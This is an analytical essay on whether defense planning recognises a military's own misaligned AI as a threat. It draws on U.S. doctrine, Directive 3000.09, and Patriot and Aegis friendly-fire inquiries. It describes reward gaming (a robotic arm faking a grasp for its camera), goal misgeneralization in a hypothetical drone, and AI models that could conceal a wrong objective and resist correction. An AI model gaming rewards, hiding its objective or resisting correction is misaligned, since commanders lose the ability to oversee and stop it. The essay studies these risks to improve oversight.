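# Whether Defense Planning Treats a Military's Own Misaligned AI as a Threat Actor

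## Threats, hazards and where a misaligned AI falls between them

Defense planning is how a government decides which dangers its armed forces should prepare for, and which forces, weapons and procedures will meet them. Most of these dangers come from other people, such as foreign armies, terrorists and spies. Others come from a military's own equipment, which can break, crash and occasionally kill the people using it. A military's own AI system may also pursue an objective nobody gave it, without an enemy directing it or a part having broken, so it fits neither category well. Militaries could plan for such a system as they plan for an enemy, manage it as they manage accidents, or overlook it because it belongs to neither activity. The evidence of which they do is incomplete because governments keep war plans and most threat assessments secret, and the publicly available doctrine, policies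 and test guidance come mostly from the United States.

American planning starts with intelligence. For each priority war plan, the Defense Intelligence Agency writes a dynamic threat assessment, which the Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021) defines as covering the capabilities and intentions of the relevant adversaries. Commanders and their staffs write the plan and work out what forces it needs. Meanwhile, the military services build and maintain those forces by setting requirements, buying and testing weapons, and training with them in exercises and wargames. When an operation begins, staffs continue to plan, prepare, execute and assess in a cycle, and commanders decide which risks to accept. Tests and exercises can still reveal a danger that nobody raised early, but usually only if someone designed them to look for it.

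### Actors and conditions

American doctrine, the official guidance on how forces operate, sorts dangers by whether someone intends harm. The U.S. Army's *Risk Management* (2021) defines a threat as "any combination of actors, entities, or forces" with the "capability and intent" to harm American forces, national interests or the homeland. The Army and the other services define a hazard as a condition that could injure or kill people, damage equipment or property, or degrade the mission. The manual's example is a wet road on which a vehicle hydroplanes and hits a tree.

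In practice the Army counts threats among the hazards, because an enemy's location, abilities and intent create hazardous conditions. Since 2006 it has managed risks from all sources in one process, instead of separating accidents from tactical dangers as it did before. An ambush and a wet road therefore go on the same worksheet. For each, staff officers estimate a probability on five levels, from frequent to unlikely, and a severity on four, from catastrophic to negligible, and read the level of risk off a matrix. A catastrophic event that they expect only seldom still rates as high risk. A misaligned weapon also fits this scheme, because it is a condition that could kill people.

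The scheme that staffs use to identify hazards gives an officer little help in finding a misaligned AI. It has six headings: mission, enemy, terrain and weather, troops and equipment, time, and civil considerations. Under "enemy", staffs ask what an opponent or outside influence could do to disrupt the operation. Under "troops and equipment", they consider training, staffing, and the maintenance and condition of the equipment. An officer who worked through the headings would check an autonomous vehicle's service record and ask whether the enemy could jam it, but none of the headings would prompt the officer to ask what objective its software acquired in training.

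Probability is also hard to estimate, because planners rely partly on what has happened to others in similar situations. Fratricide, the killing of one's own forces by friendly weapons, has such a history, and the U.S. Army gives it as an example of an "occasional" event, alongside the detonation of unexploded ordnance. A new AI model has no comparable record. If planners guessed "unlikely," they would then assume that the event will not occur.

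The definition of a threat raises a different obstacle because it requires intent. A system that attacks the wrong people because it learned the wrong objective need not intend harm in any ordinary sense, so this requirement might exclude it. The word "entities" alone would not exclude software, since the Department of Defense uses it in targeting for equipment and even for "virtual (nontangible) things". The term "adversary" is narrower still. It means a party that one's own side has acknowledged as potentially hostile, and militaries do not normally acknowledge that about their own equipment.

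The same distinction applies to force protection, the military's term for guarding its own people and property. Joint doctrine, the guidance common to all the services, once stated that force protection did not cover accidents, weather or disease. By November 2021 the dictionary's definition had dropped that exclusion, leaving "preventive measures taken to mitigate hostile actions" against the department's personnel, resources, facilities and critical information. The definition still does not cover precautions against accidents, because they do not mitigate hostile actions.

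The manual for setting weapon requirements also explicitly did not count features that guard against accidents, weather or natural hazards as force protection, according to AcqNotes' *Force Protection Key Performance Parameter*, a reference page on defense acquisition. The U.S. Air Force, by contrast, describes its approach to force protection as "all hazards/all threats".

Joint doctrine has a broader heading, protection, that includes accidents. Berkebile (2016), in *Thoughts on Force Protection*, reviewed its four parts (active defense, passive defense, emergency management and the prevention of fratricide) and judged that, as a whole, it was oriented toward external threats. Fratricide prevention covered harm from within the force, but only if it was unintentional. Berkebile, who taught at the Army's staff college, argued that "we" could be a credible enemy and that this called for a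 separate protection task. The paper was concerned with subversion from within and did not discuss machines. It credited a separate publication on security in theater with progress against insiders, meaning people who might abuse authorized access. A misaligned system would still fall into much the same gap, since it would do harm from inside the force without an enemy's direction, and "unintentional" would poorly describe behavior that the system had learned to pursue.

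### Malfunction, compromise and misalignment

Friendly systems, meaning those that one's own side operates or that others operate for it, range from weapons to office software. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." A homing missile that an operator has aimed at a particular tank is only semi-autonomous, because a person picked the target. An AI agent, which need not be a weapon, is an AI model with access to software tools that let it carry out a task over many steps, such as searching files, writing code and sending messages, with little supervision.

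Any of these can malfunction, meaning it fails to work as designed, with no enemy involved and no objective of its own. In 1991, a software error in the timing system of a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, stopped it from intercepting an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. A system can instead be compromised, meaning an outsider has altered or captured it, for example by hacking it or planting a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes its behavior).

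A system is misaligned when it pursues an objective other than the one its developers or operators intended, without an enemy having caused it to do so. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, distinguishes misalignment from compromise and unreliability, and describes two ways it can arise.

One is a reward that the system can game. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a system tries out actions and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. In one experiment, people watched a robotic arm through a camera and gave feedback on whether it was grasping an object. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp and earned the reward.

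Training conditions can also mislead an agent even when the reward is sound. One agent was trained on obstacle courses where a coin always lay at the far right. Going right and getting the coin earned the same score, so training didn't distinguish between them. On new courses with the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand edge.

Neither the arm nor the agent had any concept of deception. CNAS adds that the most advanced language models have the general capacity to recognize a mismatch between their objective and the intended one, and to conceal it. Even without concealment, some ordinary expectations about equipment don't hold for a misaligned system. Improving an unreliable system usually helps, but improving a targeting system that has learned the wrong targets may just help it find more of them. A system with the wrong objective can also behave correctly for as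 long as the tests resemble its training. Its errors may compound, because it keeps working toward the same wrong end and is more likely to counteract attempts at correction.

Operators have lost control of an AI system when they can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop it, and misalignment is only one possible cause. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) found researchers applying the phrase "loss of control" to human oversight that fails to constrain an AI, to AI systems operating outside human control, and to systems that actively undermine that control. Much of this literature is concerned with misaligned AI, but the paper defines control as people's ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which they can lose through disruption alone, without any AI gaining control. A military has reason to define loss of control this broadly, because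 a dead radio link takes even a well-aligned aircraft out of its operator's control. Conversely, a misaligned aircraft may remain under control for years if somebody notices the problem and can still switch it off.

### A drone leaves its assigned area

Suppose a commander sends an armed autonomous drone to search a marked area for enemy radars, and after twenty minutes it flies out of the area. Directive 3000.09 requires designers to build such a weapon to complete its engagements within the time and area that its commander and operators intend, or else to break off or get further input from an operator. That design has not worked here, and several quite different causes could look alike on the operator's screen, at least at first.

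If the cause is a broken sensor, the drone has malfunctioned. Its navigation unit has drifted, so the computed position is ten kilometers off and shows the drone still inside the area. Comparing that position with radar tracks reveals the error, and mechanics replace the unit. Other drones of the same type are probably fine, unless they carry parts from the same bad batch.

An enemy can cause the same error in a working drone by sending it a false signal. A transmitter on the ground imitates the navigation satellites, and the drone's receiver computes a false position. This is hostile action but not compromise, because the enemy has deceived the drone without altering or capturing it. The closest term in the Department of Defense's dictionary is electromagnetic intrusion, the deliberate insertion of energy into transmission paths to deceive or confuse operators. Defending against it is part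 of electromagnetic warfare. The signal may mislead every similar drone in range, and the enemy will probably change it once the defenders adapt.

A hacked controller is a compromise in the full sense. The drone's computed position is right and it follows its commands correctly, but an intruder is sending them. Defenders cut the link, change the encryption keys and search their networks because they assume the intruder will try again.

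The drone can also go astray without a malfunction or enemy interference. In the simulator where it trained, the assigned area always contained the strongest radar in the region, so searching the area and flying toward the strongest signal earned the same reward. The drone learned to fly toward the signal. Over the real battlefield, a powerful allied radar is transmitting from outside the area, and the drone heads for it. Its position reading is accurate, and its software is exactly what the developers delivered. New sensors would not help, and a more sensitive receiver would make matters worse by picking up radars farther away. A search for intruders would find nobody. Every drone running the same model has learned the same goal, which makes this a common-cause failure, in which a single cause defeats several supposedly independent systems at once. If the commander sends up a replacement,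 it may well do the same thing.

The Department of Defense directive divides responsibility for these cases among several offices, and much of it falls to the military departments (Army, Navy and Air Force) that design and buy the weapons.

| Cause | Category | Who has the case |
|---|---|---|
| Broken sensor | Malfunction | The military department, under the system-safety standard MIL-STD-882E; the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees testing for the risk of failures |
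| False signal | Enemy deception | The military department, which must make the AI resilient to spoofing; the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation judges systems under possible enemy action |
| Hacked controller | Compromise | The military department, under the department-wide cybersecurity instruction; the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer monitors cybersecurity |
| Wrongly learned goal | Misalignment | No office by name; the military department tests for "unanticipated emergent behavior", and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer issues guidance on testing AI |

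Several of the directive's general provisions could help detect or correct the drone's wrongly learned goal. Weapons must be tested for emergent behavior, and before fielding, reviewers must verify that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. Operators must also have clear procedures for deactivating its functions. But the directive makes no one responsible for checking whether the drone learned the objective its designers intended. Its definition of failure lists malfunctions, cyberattacks and jamming together as causes.

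One argument for leaving things that way is that in the first minutes the operator has to call the drone back or shut it down, whatever the cause. CNAS also points out that a compromised model may behave much like a misaligned one, and many of the same tools help to detect and contain both. The cause matters more once the immediate danger is over, when somebody has to decide whether to repair one aircraft, change the navigation signal, search the network or ground the fleet. A staff that classifies the wrongly learned goal as a malfunction will probably repair one aircraft and keep flying the rest.

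A planning process treats the misaligned drone separately if it names the case, gives it its own assumptions and assigns a response. The name has to distinguish the case from malfunction and compromise. "Unintended behavior" is too broad because it also covers the broken sensor. The assumptions would include that the whole fleet may share the fault, that good results in earlier tests may be weak evidence of safety, and that the system may resist correction. A response means a procedure and a person with the authority to carry it out, in this case by grounding every aircraft that runs the model. A process can meet one of these criteria and fail the others. The Army's risk worksheet, for example, would supply a response once an officer listed the drone as a hazard, since the officer would then have to propose controls and a commander would have to accept or refuse the remaining risk. But the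 officer would have to think of the case unprompted and work out the assumptions alone.

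## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and other friendly-fire cases involving automation

Automated weapons have killed people on their own side without any enemy interference, and the inquiries afterward record what militaries looked for and what they fixed. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the Patriot, the U.S. Army's main air and missile defense system, shot down a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Between those two incidents, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery. From the outside, the shootdowns look like misalignment, since a weapon selected and attacked aircraft on its own side. Whether the two are actually similar depends on how the batteries selected their targets and what their crews could do about it.

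### How a Patriot battery engages a target

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and launchers. The radar detects objects in the sky and sends its data to a computer in the control station, according to journalist Kelsey Atherton's Brookings commentary *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. The computer calculates where an interceptor missile could meet the target. After launch, the battery can redirect the interceptor by radio, and the interceptor's own radar tracks the target at the end of the flight.

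Before launch, the computer has to classify the object. It joins successive radar readings into a track, which operators see as a symbol on their screens, and compares the track's flight path and other characteristics with stored criteria for each kind of threat. The two kinds that mattered in 2003 were ballistic missiles, which climb and then fall toward their targets along an arc, and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions. A Patriot crew that sees an anti-radiation missile coming is therefore itself under attack.

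The computer also uses identification friend or foe (IFF). The battery transmits a signal, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft automatically sends back a code. Coalition aircraft over Iraq used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, and an encrypted one, Mode 4. A missing reply counts toward a hostile classification, but the transponder may have failed or the battery may lack the right code.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two operating modes for the Patriot system. In semi-automatic mode, the system does not fire until an operator authorizes it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes, operators can abort an interceptor in flight. They are also supposed to apply the rules of engagement and consider information the radar cannot supply, such as which friendly aircraft are due back.

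John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Commanders in a nuclear war would have accepted a high risk of error. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, where many more aircraft can be mistaken for missiles, and the Army fielded it in 1984 with guidance that crews should not use automatic mode. The Army then gave the Patriot the added job of stopping ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for operators to handle each step themselves. Crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in 1991, and Hawley thinks the Army came to trust it far too much afterward. The mode also gave operators few ways to influence an engagement short of halting it.

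### The Tornado

Early on March 23, 2003, local time, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes a British board of inquiry's findings on the loss of the second. The pilot began descending toward the base at about 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew on the ground, watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. The battery sent an identification friend-or-foe (IFF) query to the track and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defense, as the rules of engagement allowed, and the interceptor killed both airmen instantly.

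The Patriot's computer used very broad criteria to identify anti-radiation missiles, so it misclassified the Tornado as one. Programmers had based the criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a descending jet matched them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the classification and the engagement, but the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Ground crew had tested the IFF before engine start, but investigators found no firm evidence that it answered any interrogation during the mission. The battery also had not loaded the Mode 1 codes, which the board thought made the accident more likely.

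The crew also had little outside help. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighboring battery. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the computer was in charge. With a wider view of the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognize the track as friendly.

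The Ministry of Defence said the crew had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's program for fitting equipment to its users, put the time at less than 10 seconds. The two figures may measure from different points. Even a short delay could have mattered, because the British board judged that the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

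U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, concluded more narrowly that a failure of the aircraft's transponder had led the Patriot to misidentify it, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The crew had followed existing procedures, and investigators found no negligence. The British board counted the transponder as one of eight contributory factors, along with the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, training and the routes that planners had assigned to returning aircraft. Presenting the board's summary to Parliament, Ivor Caplin, a junior defense minister, said that no single cause was to blame (Caplin, 2004). The two conclusions point to different remedies, because a broken transponder affects one aircraft, or perhaps one type, whereas other Patriot batteries probably shared the criteria and the training.

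### The F-16 and the F/A-18

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile that disabled the battery. Nobody was hurt. Pilots already feared flying in airspace that Patriots covered because the radars locked on to them so often, according to *Machine Failing* (Ding 2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, reports that the pilot believed the battery was an enemy air-defense system. This was therefore a second mistaken identification, not a deliberate decision to destroy a malfunctioning friendly system.

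By then Army commanders wanted a second look before the Patriot fired, so batteries had put their launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. The system could still track targets but could not launch until someone returned a launcher to ready.

In early April the system falsely detected a ballistic missile. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference, and Ding adds that Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft could produce such "ghost tracks". The tactical director at battalion headquarters, meaning only to prepare for an engagement, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries under its command were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired. Near the predicted meeting point, the interceptor's seeker began searching for a ballistic missile and found the F/A-18 instead.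 The interceptor destroyed the aircraft and killed the pilot.

In this account nobody decided to shoot, because the precaution had turned a routine readiness order into an order to fire. A 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report, cited by Brookings, found instead that the Patriot recommended firing and the operator approved "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him." The accounts differ on whether a person authorized the launch, but in both a person nominally supervised the system and did not catch the error.

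An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought the board was judging unfairly with hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The Air Force, which controlled the airspace, then barred the Patriots from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defense. The shootdowns stopped, but so did all other Patriot launches. Hawley considered it lucky that no more ballistic missiles came, because they often leave too little time to ask for permission.

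### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board reviewed the Patriot's whole record in the war and judged its missile defense favorably. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. None of the nine caused damage or deaths. Over the same 30 days, however, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or individual flights. The board put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1.

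When real targets are this rare, a large share of the targets that even a very accurate classifier reports will be false. Suppose the computer misclassifies one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile and detects every real missile. Over 41,000 flights, it would be expected to report about four false targets. With the nine real missiles, that makes 13 targets, nearly a third of them friendly aircraft. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles, the same error rate would have made friendly aircraft less than half a percent of the targets. To keep that share to 1 percent with only nine missiles, the computer could misclassify no more than about one flight in 450,000.

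U.S. Patriot units made 11 engagements, two of which destroyed friendly aircraft, and Hawley reported a fratricide rate of 18 percent. Ding gives 25 percent, or three out of 12, because he includes the F-16 incident, in which the Patriot did not fire. The two losses amount to about one per 20,000 coalition flights. Neither the rate per engagement nor the rate per flight is a clean measure of the computer's accuracy. Some misclassifications did not end in a launch, and the F/A-18 was shot down because of a track that matched no real object. Many batteries could also observe the same flight. The Defense Science Board estimated that the roughly 60 deployed units had millions of chances to observe friendly aircraft, so even a very rare failure could kill someone.

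A crew in 2003 therefore had good reason to doubt a missile symbol that a crew under heavy missile attack should have believed, but their training had not prepared them to doubt it. The board found that operators had learned to trust largely automatic software, which suited heavy missile attacks but worked poorly when many friendly aircraft were in the sky. The board recommended giving operators more control, supported by new displays, software and training.

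The board also found that Mode 4 IFF had performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and its members were "puzzled" that nobody had gathered enough support to fix it. It found too that air-defense systems shared too little information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Until IFF worked reliably, the board wanted extra safeguards such as safe corridors for returning aircraft.

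### Crew training or software development

Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, where the Army trained its air defenders, asked Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory to find out how the Patriot force had got into this position. In an email, he described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." The team spent much of the summer and fall of 2004 reading the inquiry files, interviewing specialists and watching crews train.

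In 2007, Hawley traced the shootdowns to problems that began long before the war. Designers had automated the Patriot without working out which tasks would be left for people, or whether people could perform them. Operational tests showed that the computer sometimes misclassified tracks, but upgrades did not fully fix the problem and warnings about it did not reach the crews. The Army then assigned inexperienced soldiers to key positions and drilled them in routines. The Army's own board of inquiry called the Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

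Hawley also argued more generally in a 2017 essay that people are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right and stepping in on the rare occasions when it is wrong. An operator who has not been following the situation must first work out what is happening, and may not have time to correct the error. If the crew is poorly trained, a human-supervised automated weapon is in practice fully automated. Hawley wanted longer training built around hard and ambiguous cases, and crews who stayed in the job long enough to become expert.

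Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, traces the main causes back to how the Pentagon buys software. It has usually followed a "waterfall" sequence in which officials write the requirements, contractors design and build the system, and soldiers try it near the end, when major changes are too expensive. Ding argues that this leads to confusing controls, leaves some dangers undiscovered and makes the known ones hard to remove. The 1991 failure at Dhahran is one of his examples. Specialists knew about the Patriot's timing error and had written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect soldiers to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

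Ding points out that testers had identified the risk of mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles before the 2003 shootdowns. He doubts that even an experienced crew could have done much about it with so little time and information. More contact between soldiers and programmers during development might have produced criteria that crews could adapt to the missiles present in Iraq.

The two accounts overlap a good deal. Ding relies on Hawley for much of his evidence, and Hawley also criticizes the Pentagon's one-way development process. They differ most over how much a better crew could have achieved. The Tornado case partly supports Hawley, because the British board thought that waiting would probably have corrected the classification. But the crew had no IFF reply, no Mode 1 codes and no direct link to headquarters, and their training gave them little reason to wait. Holding fire on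 a missile that seemed to be coming straight at them would have taken unusual confidence, so Ding's explanation of that case seems stronger.

The argument is less convincing for the F/A-18. Ding accepts that the ghost track was hard to foresee during development and fits better with "normal accident" theory, which holds that complex, fast-moving systems will sometimes fail through combinations of events nobody expected. The launch, however, points to a need for better training, a clearer display, or both, because the tactical director did not know that readying a launcher would fire it.

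### The Gettysburg and Kuwait

The Navy's comparable system, Aegis, combines radar with weapons control and automates much of target classification. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The crew reported that the plane was descending toward them, although Aegis had correctly recorded it climbing. Ding traces the mistake partly to the display, which did not show how fast altitude was changing, so operators had to compare readings themselves.

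Another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down a Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea on December 22, 2024. The cruiser was escorting the carrier USS Harry S. Truman, whose group had just carried out its first strikes on the Houthis, the Yemeni armed movement then attacking ships in the area. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected. As the jets returned to the carrier, a new watch took over in the cruiser's combat information center. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know the ship's IFF system was malfunctioning.

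The team's screens showed the jets as "unknown", and the team took them for enemy cruise missiles, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The ship fired at two of them. The first missile destroyed its target after both aviators had ejected, and the second deactivated before impact. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

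Investigators found faults in the equipment and in how people used it. A second system for locating friendly forces was also defective, and the carrier group had trained together less than planned, Task & Purpose reports. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* adds that the ship had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed. The crew should still have recognized the jets as friendly from other available data. Investigators concluded that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that the team could not help restore it. Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* quotes the investigators' judgment that the decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent".

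Automation contributed to this shootdown by failing to identify friendly jets, but the captain decided to fire. The Navy spent $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis afterward, so it did not treat the shootdown purely as a personal failing. Unlike the Patriot crews, who trusted a computer that had labeled jets as missiles, the Gettysburg's crew saw the label "unknown" and concluded for themselves that the jets were missiles.

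Much less is known about the loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait on March 2, 2026, during the war with Iran. U.S. Central Command's statement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), said that Kuwaiti air defenses mistakenly shot them down during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six aircrew survived. Within days, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) linked the incident to the dangers of military AI and said a Patriot was generally suspected.

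Other early reports suggested that Patriot was not responsible. AirData News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait* relayed preliminary assessments that a single Kuwaiti fighter had fired three missiles. If that is correct, the pilot may well have made the immediate mistake, though a ground controller or a faulty data link could have contributed. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, found in September that public information still did not fully explain the misidentification. Investigators have not publicly established that automation played any part, so the case is weak evidence about automated weapons, let alone AI.

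An American aircraft shot down a U.S. F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on December 4, 2026, and that investigation is also still open. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reported that two days later the Pentagon announced it would stop saying "friendly fire" and use "Incorrect Targeting" for any engagement of U.S. or allied forces by friendly units. The new term describes the outcome but not the cause, so it would apply equally to a pilot's mistake, a ghost track and a weapon that had learned to seek the wrong targets.

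### What the changes after 2003 fixed

After the Patriot shootdowns, the U.S. Army mostly worked on identification and supervision. It wrote new software and tested a larger command post, modeled on a warship's combat information center, that would take firing decisions away from a two-person crew in a van. It added incidents like those of 2003 to training and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. The head of Britain's Strike Command wanted every aircraft to complete an IFF check after takeoff and wanted the Tornado's cockpit to warn of any IFF failure.

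These measures were only partly successful. Hawley reported that in a 2006 test of the new Patriot software, simulated fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent", and the crews had not reached the required standard. Eleven years later, he found that the Army had finally accepted that the system could be wrong but had not made training much longer. Similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

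The rules for automatic mode also changed, but they do not protect an aircraft that the computer has labeled a missile. According to Brookings, Army doctrine now requires crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles manually. Against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, crews may choose either mode and typically use automatic. In 2003 the Patriot classified the friendly aircraft it shot down as those two kinds of missile. Protection in such cases would have to come from better classification or from the Air Force's control over firing, which was still in place in 2017.

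All of these changes are based on the assumption that the weapon's objective is sound and that the danger comes from bad information or weak oversight. That was reasonable for the Patriot, because programmers wrote its criteria and the computer checked each track against them. The clearest evidence is the British board's finding about Mode 4, which means that one correct reply from the Tornado would have prevented the engagement. The drone that learned to fly toward the strongest radar signal, unlike the Patriot, had acquired its goal through training, and accurate information would not have corrected its course.

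The criteria themselves could be called a wrong objective, since the designers wanted the Patriot to fire at anti-radiation missiles but wrote a description that also fitted a descending jet. The specification for the robotic arm that earned its reward by only appearing to grasp an object similarly failed to capture what people meant. Unlike the arm, the Patriot did not exploit the gap. It applied an overly broad rule that engineers could read and tighten, and it did nothing to resist correction, ceasing fire when the Air Force withdrew permission.

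The remedies would only partly work against a misaligned weapon. Requiring a person to approve each shot could still prevent some attacks, if the person could tell that the target was wrong. Teaching operators to question a classification helps when the computer can show them which measurements led to it. If a model could conceal its objective, the crew would need evidence from another source. The isolated Patriot battery in Kuwait did not have such evidence even to catch an ordinary mistake.

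## What policy on autonomous weapons and military AI says about loss of control

The United States had no policy on autonomous weapons when Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets in 2003. The Department of Defense issued its first, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. In 2026 the department published an AI strategy that prioritized speed, and President Trump signed a memorandum ordering another revision of the directive. Designers, testers and reviewers use these documents to decide what a weapon has to withstand. If the documents cover only loss of control caused by an intruder, a program office could comply with all of them without examining whether control could be lost without one.

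### Enemy action and coding errors in one definition

Directive 3000.09 is meant to make "unintended engagements" rarer and less harmful. The Department of Defense defines these as uses of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. The definition does not depend on the cause, so the loss of the Tornado would qualify whether it resulted from a failed transponder, a hacker or a goal the computer had acquired in training.

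The directive defines a "failure" as an "actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality", or an inability "to perform as intended or designed". It lists possible causes, starting with human error, poor human-machine interaction, malfunctions, degraded communications and coding errors. The list continues with enemy cyberattacks, supply chain infiltration, jamming, spoofing, decoys and other enemy action, and ends with "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". The 2012 list began in almost the same words, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted when the directive came out.

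The drone that learned to fly toward the strongest radar signal would count as a failure, since it does not perform as its designers intended. "Degradation" and "loss" fit poorly, because the drone never had the intended goal. The list of causes is open-ended, so it could include a wrongly learned goal, but the closest listed cause is an unanticipated situation on the battlefield. An investigator who chose that cause would blame the allied radar outside the search area. The obvious remedy would be to warn crews about allied radars, but the next drone might then fly toward some other strong signal.

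It makes sense to keep all the causes together because senior officials who approve a weapon need to know the total risk that it will hit the wrong target, and a closed list would encourage designers to ignore any cause it left out. Testers, however, need different evidence for each cause. For enemy action, the directive adds detail missing from its definition by requiring that weapons work against "adaptive adversaries", be protected against tampering, and undergo repeated cyber tests. For a wrongly learned goal, it gives testers little more than the requirement to analyze emergent behavior.

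The definition also limits how much safety the department asks for. Minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, and the directive specifically rejects reaching the lowest possible risk by never firing. This is how the Army's risk worksheet treats a hazard. Nobody sets an acceptable level for enemy attacks in quite the same way, because an enemy will look for whatever risks the defenders have accepted.

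### "Loss of control" in 2012 and 2023

The Department of Defense's 2012 directive required weapons to be robust against failures that could lead to unintended engagements or to "loss of control of the ...". The quoted phrase describes a weapon taken over by someone else. It doesn't cover a weapon that obeys nobody, even though the operator has lost control in that case too.

Before its glossary, the 2012 text mentions loss of control of a system 11 times, and eight of those mentions leave out the unauthorized parties. For instance, the military departments had to design weapons to minimize failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system". The shorter wording is probably an abbreviation, since one of the eight passages refers back to the policy paragraph that contains the full phrase. Still, the shorter wording seemed to give reviewers grounds to ask what would happen if a weapon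 stopped responding to its crew without anyone else taking control of it.

The 2023 revision dropped the phrase and changed several related provisions.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What a robust weapon should prevent | Failures leading to unintended engagements or loss of control "to unauthorized parties" | Failures, with success measured in unintended engagements |
| What the strength of safety and security features should depend on | The consequences of an unintended engagement or of loss of control "to unauthorized parties" | The consequences of an unintended engagement or of "unauthorized parties interfering" with the system |
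| What the military departments should design against | Failures leading to unintended engagements or "loss of control of the system" | Failures |
| Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft that lose their communications link | Needed senior approval unless designed not to select and attack new targets by themselves | No specific rule on lost links, but weapons with an autonomous mode generally need senior approval |
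| Emergent behavior that testers should analyze | Behavior caused by "complex operational environments" | Any unanticipated emergent behavior |

"Interfering" covers more than the old wording did, because an enemy can disrupt a weapon without taking it over. But it still requires a party who interferes. If a weapon ignored a recall order, circled for an hour and crashed in an empty desert, it would have failed under the 2023 definition, but preventing that crash would not advance the directive's stated goal of fewer unintended engagements.

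Two of the other changes bear more directly on friendly systems. The 2012 rule on lost links addressed a way of losing control that can happen without an enemy. A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed craft could skip review by senior officials only if it was designed not to choose new targets after the link dropped. Under the 2023 text, a drone designed to keep choosing targets by itself after losing its link has an autonomous mode, so it would generally need senior approval too. The practical effect is similar, but the directive no longer specifies what such a weapon should do when it loses its link. The testing language improved because it no longer attributes emergent behavior to the environment, and so allows for behavior that comes from training.

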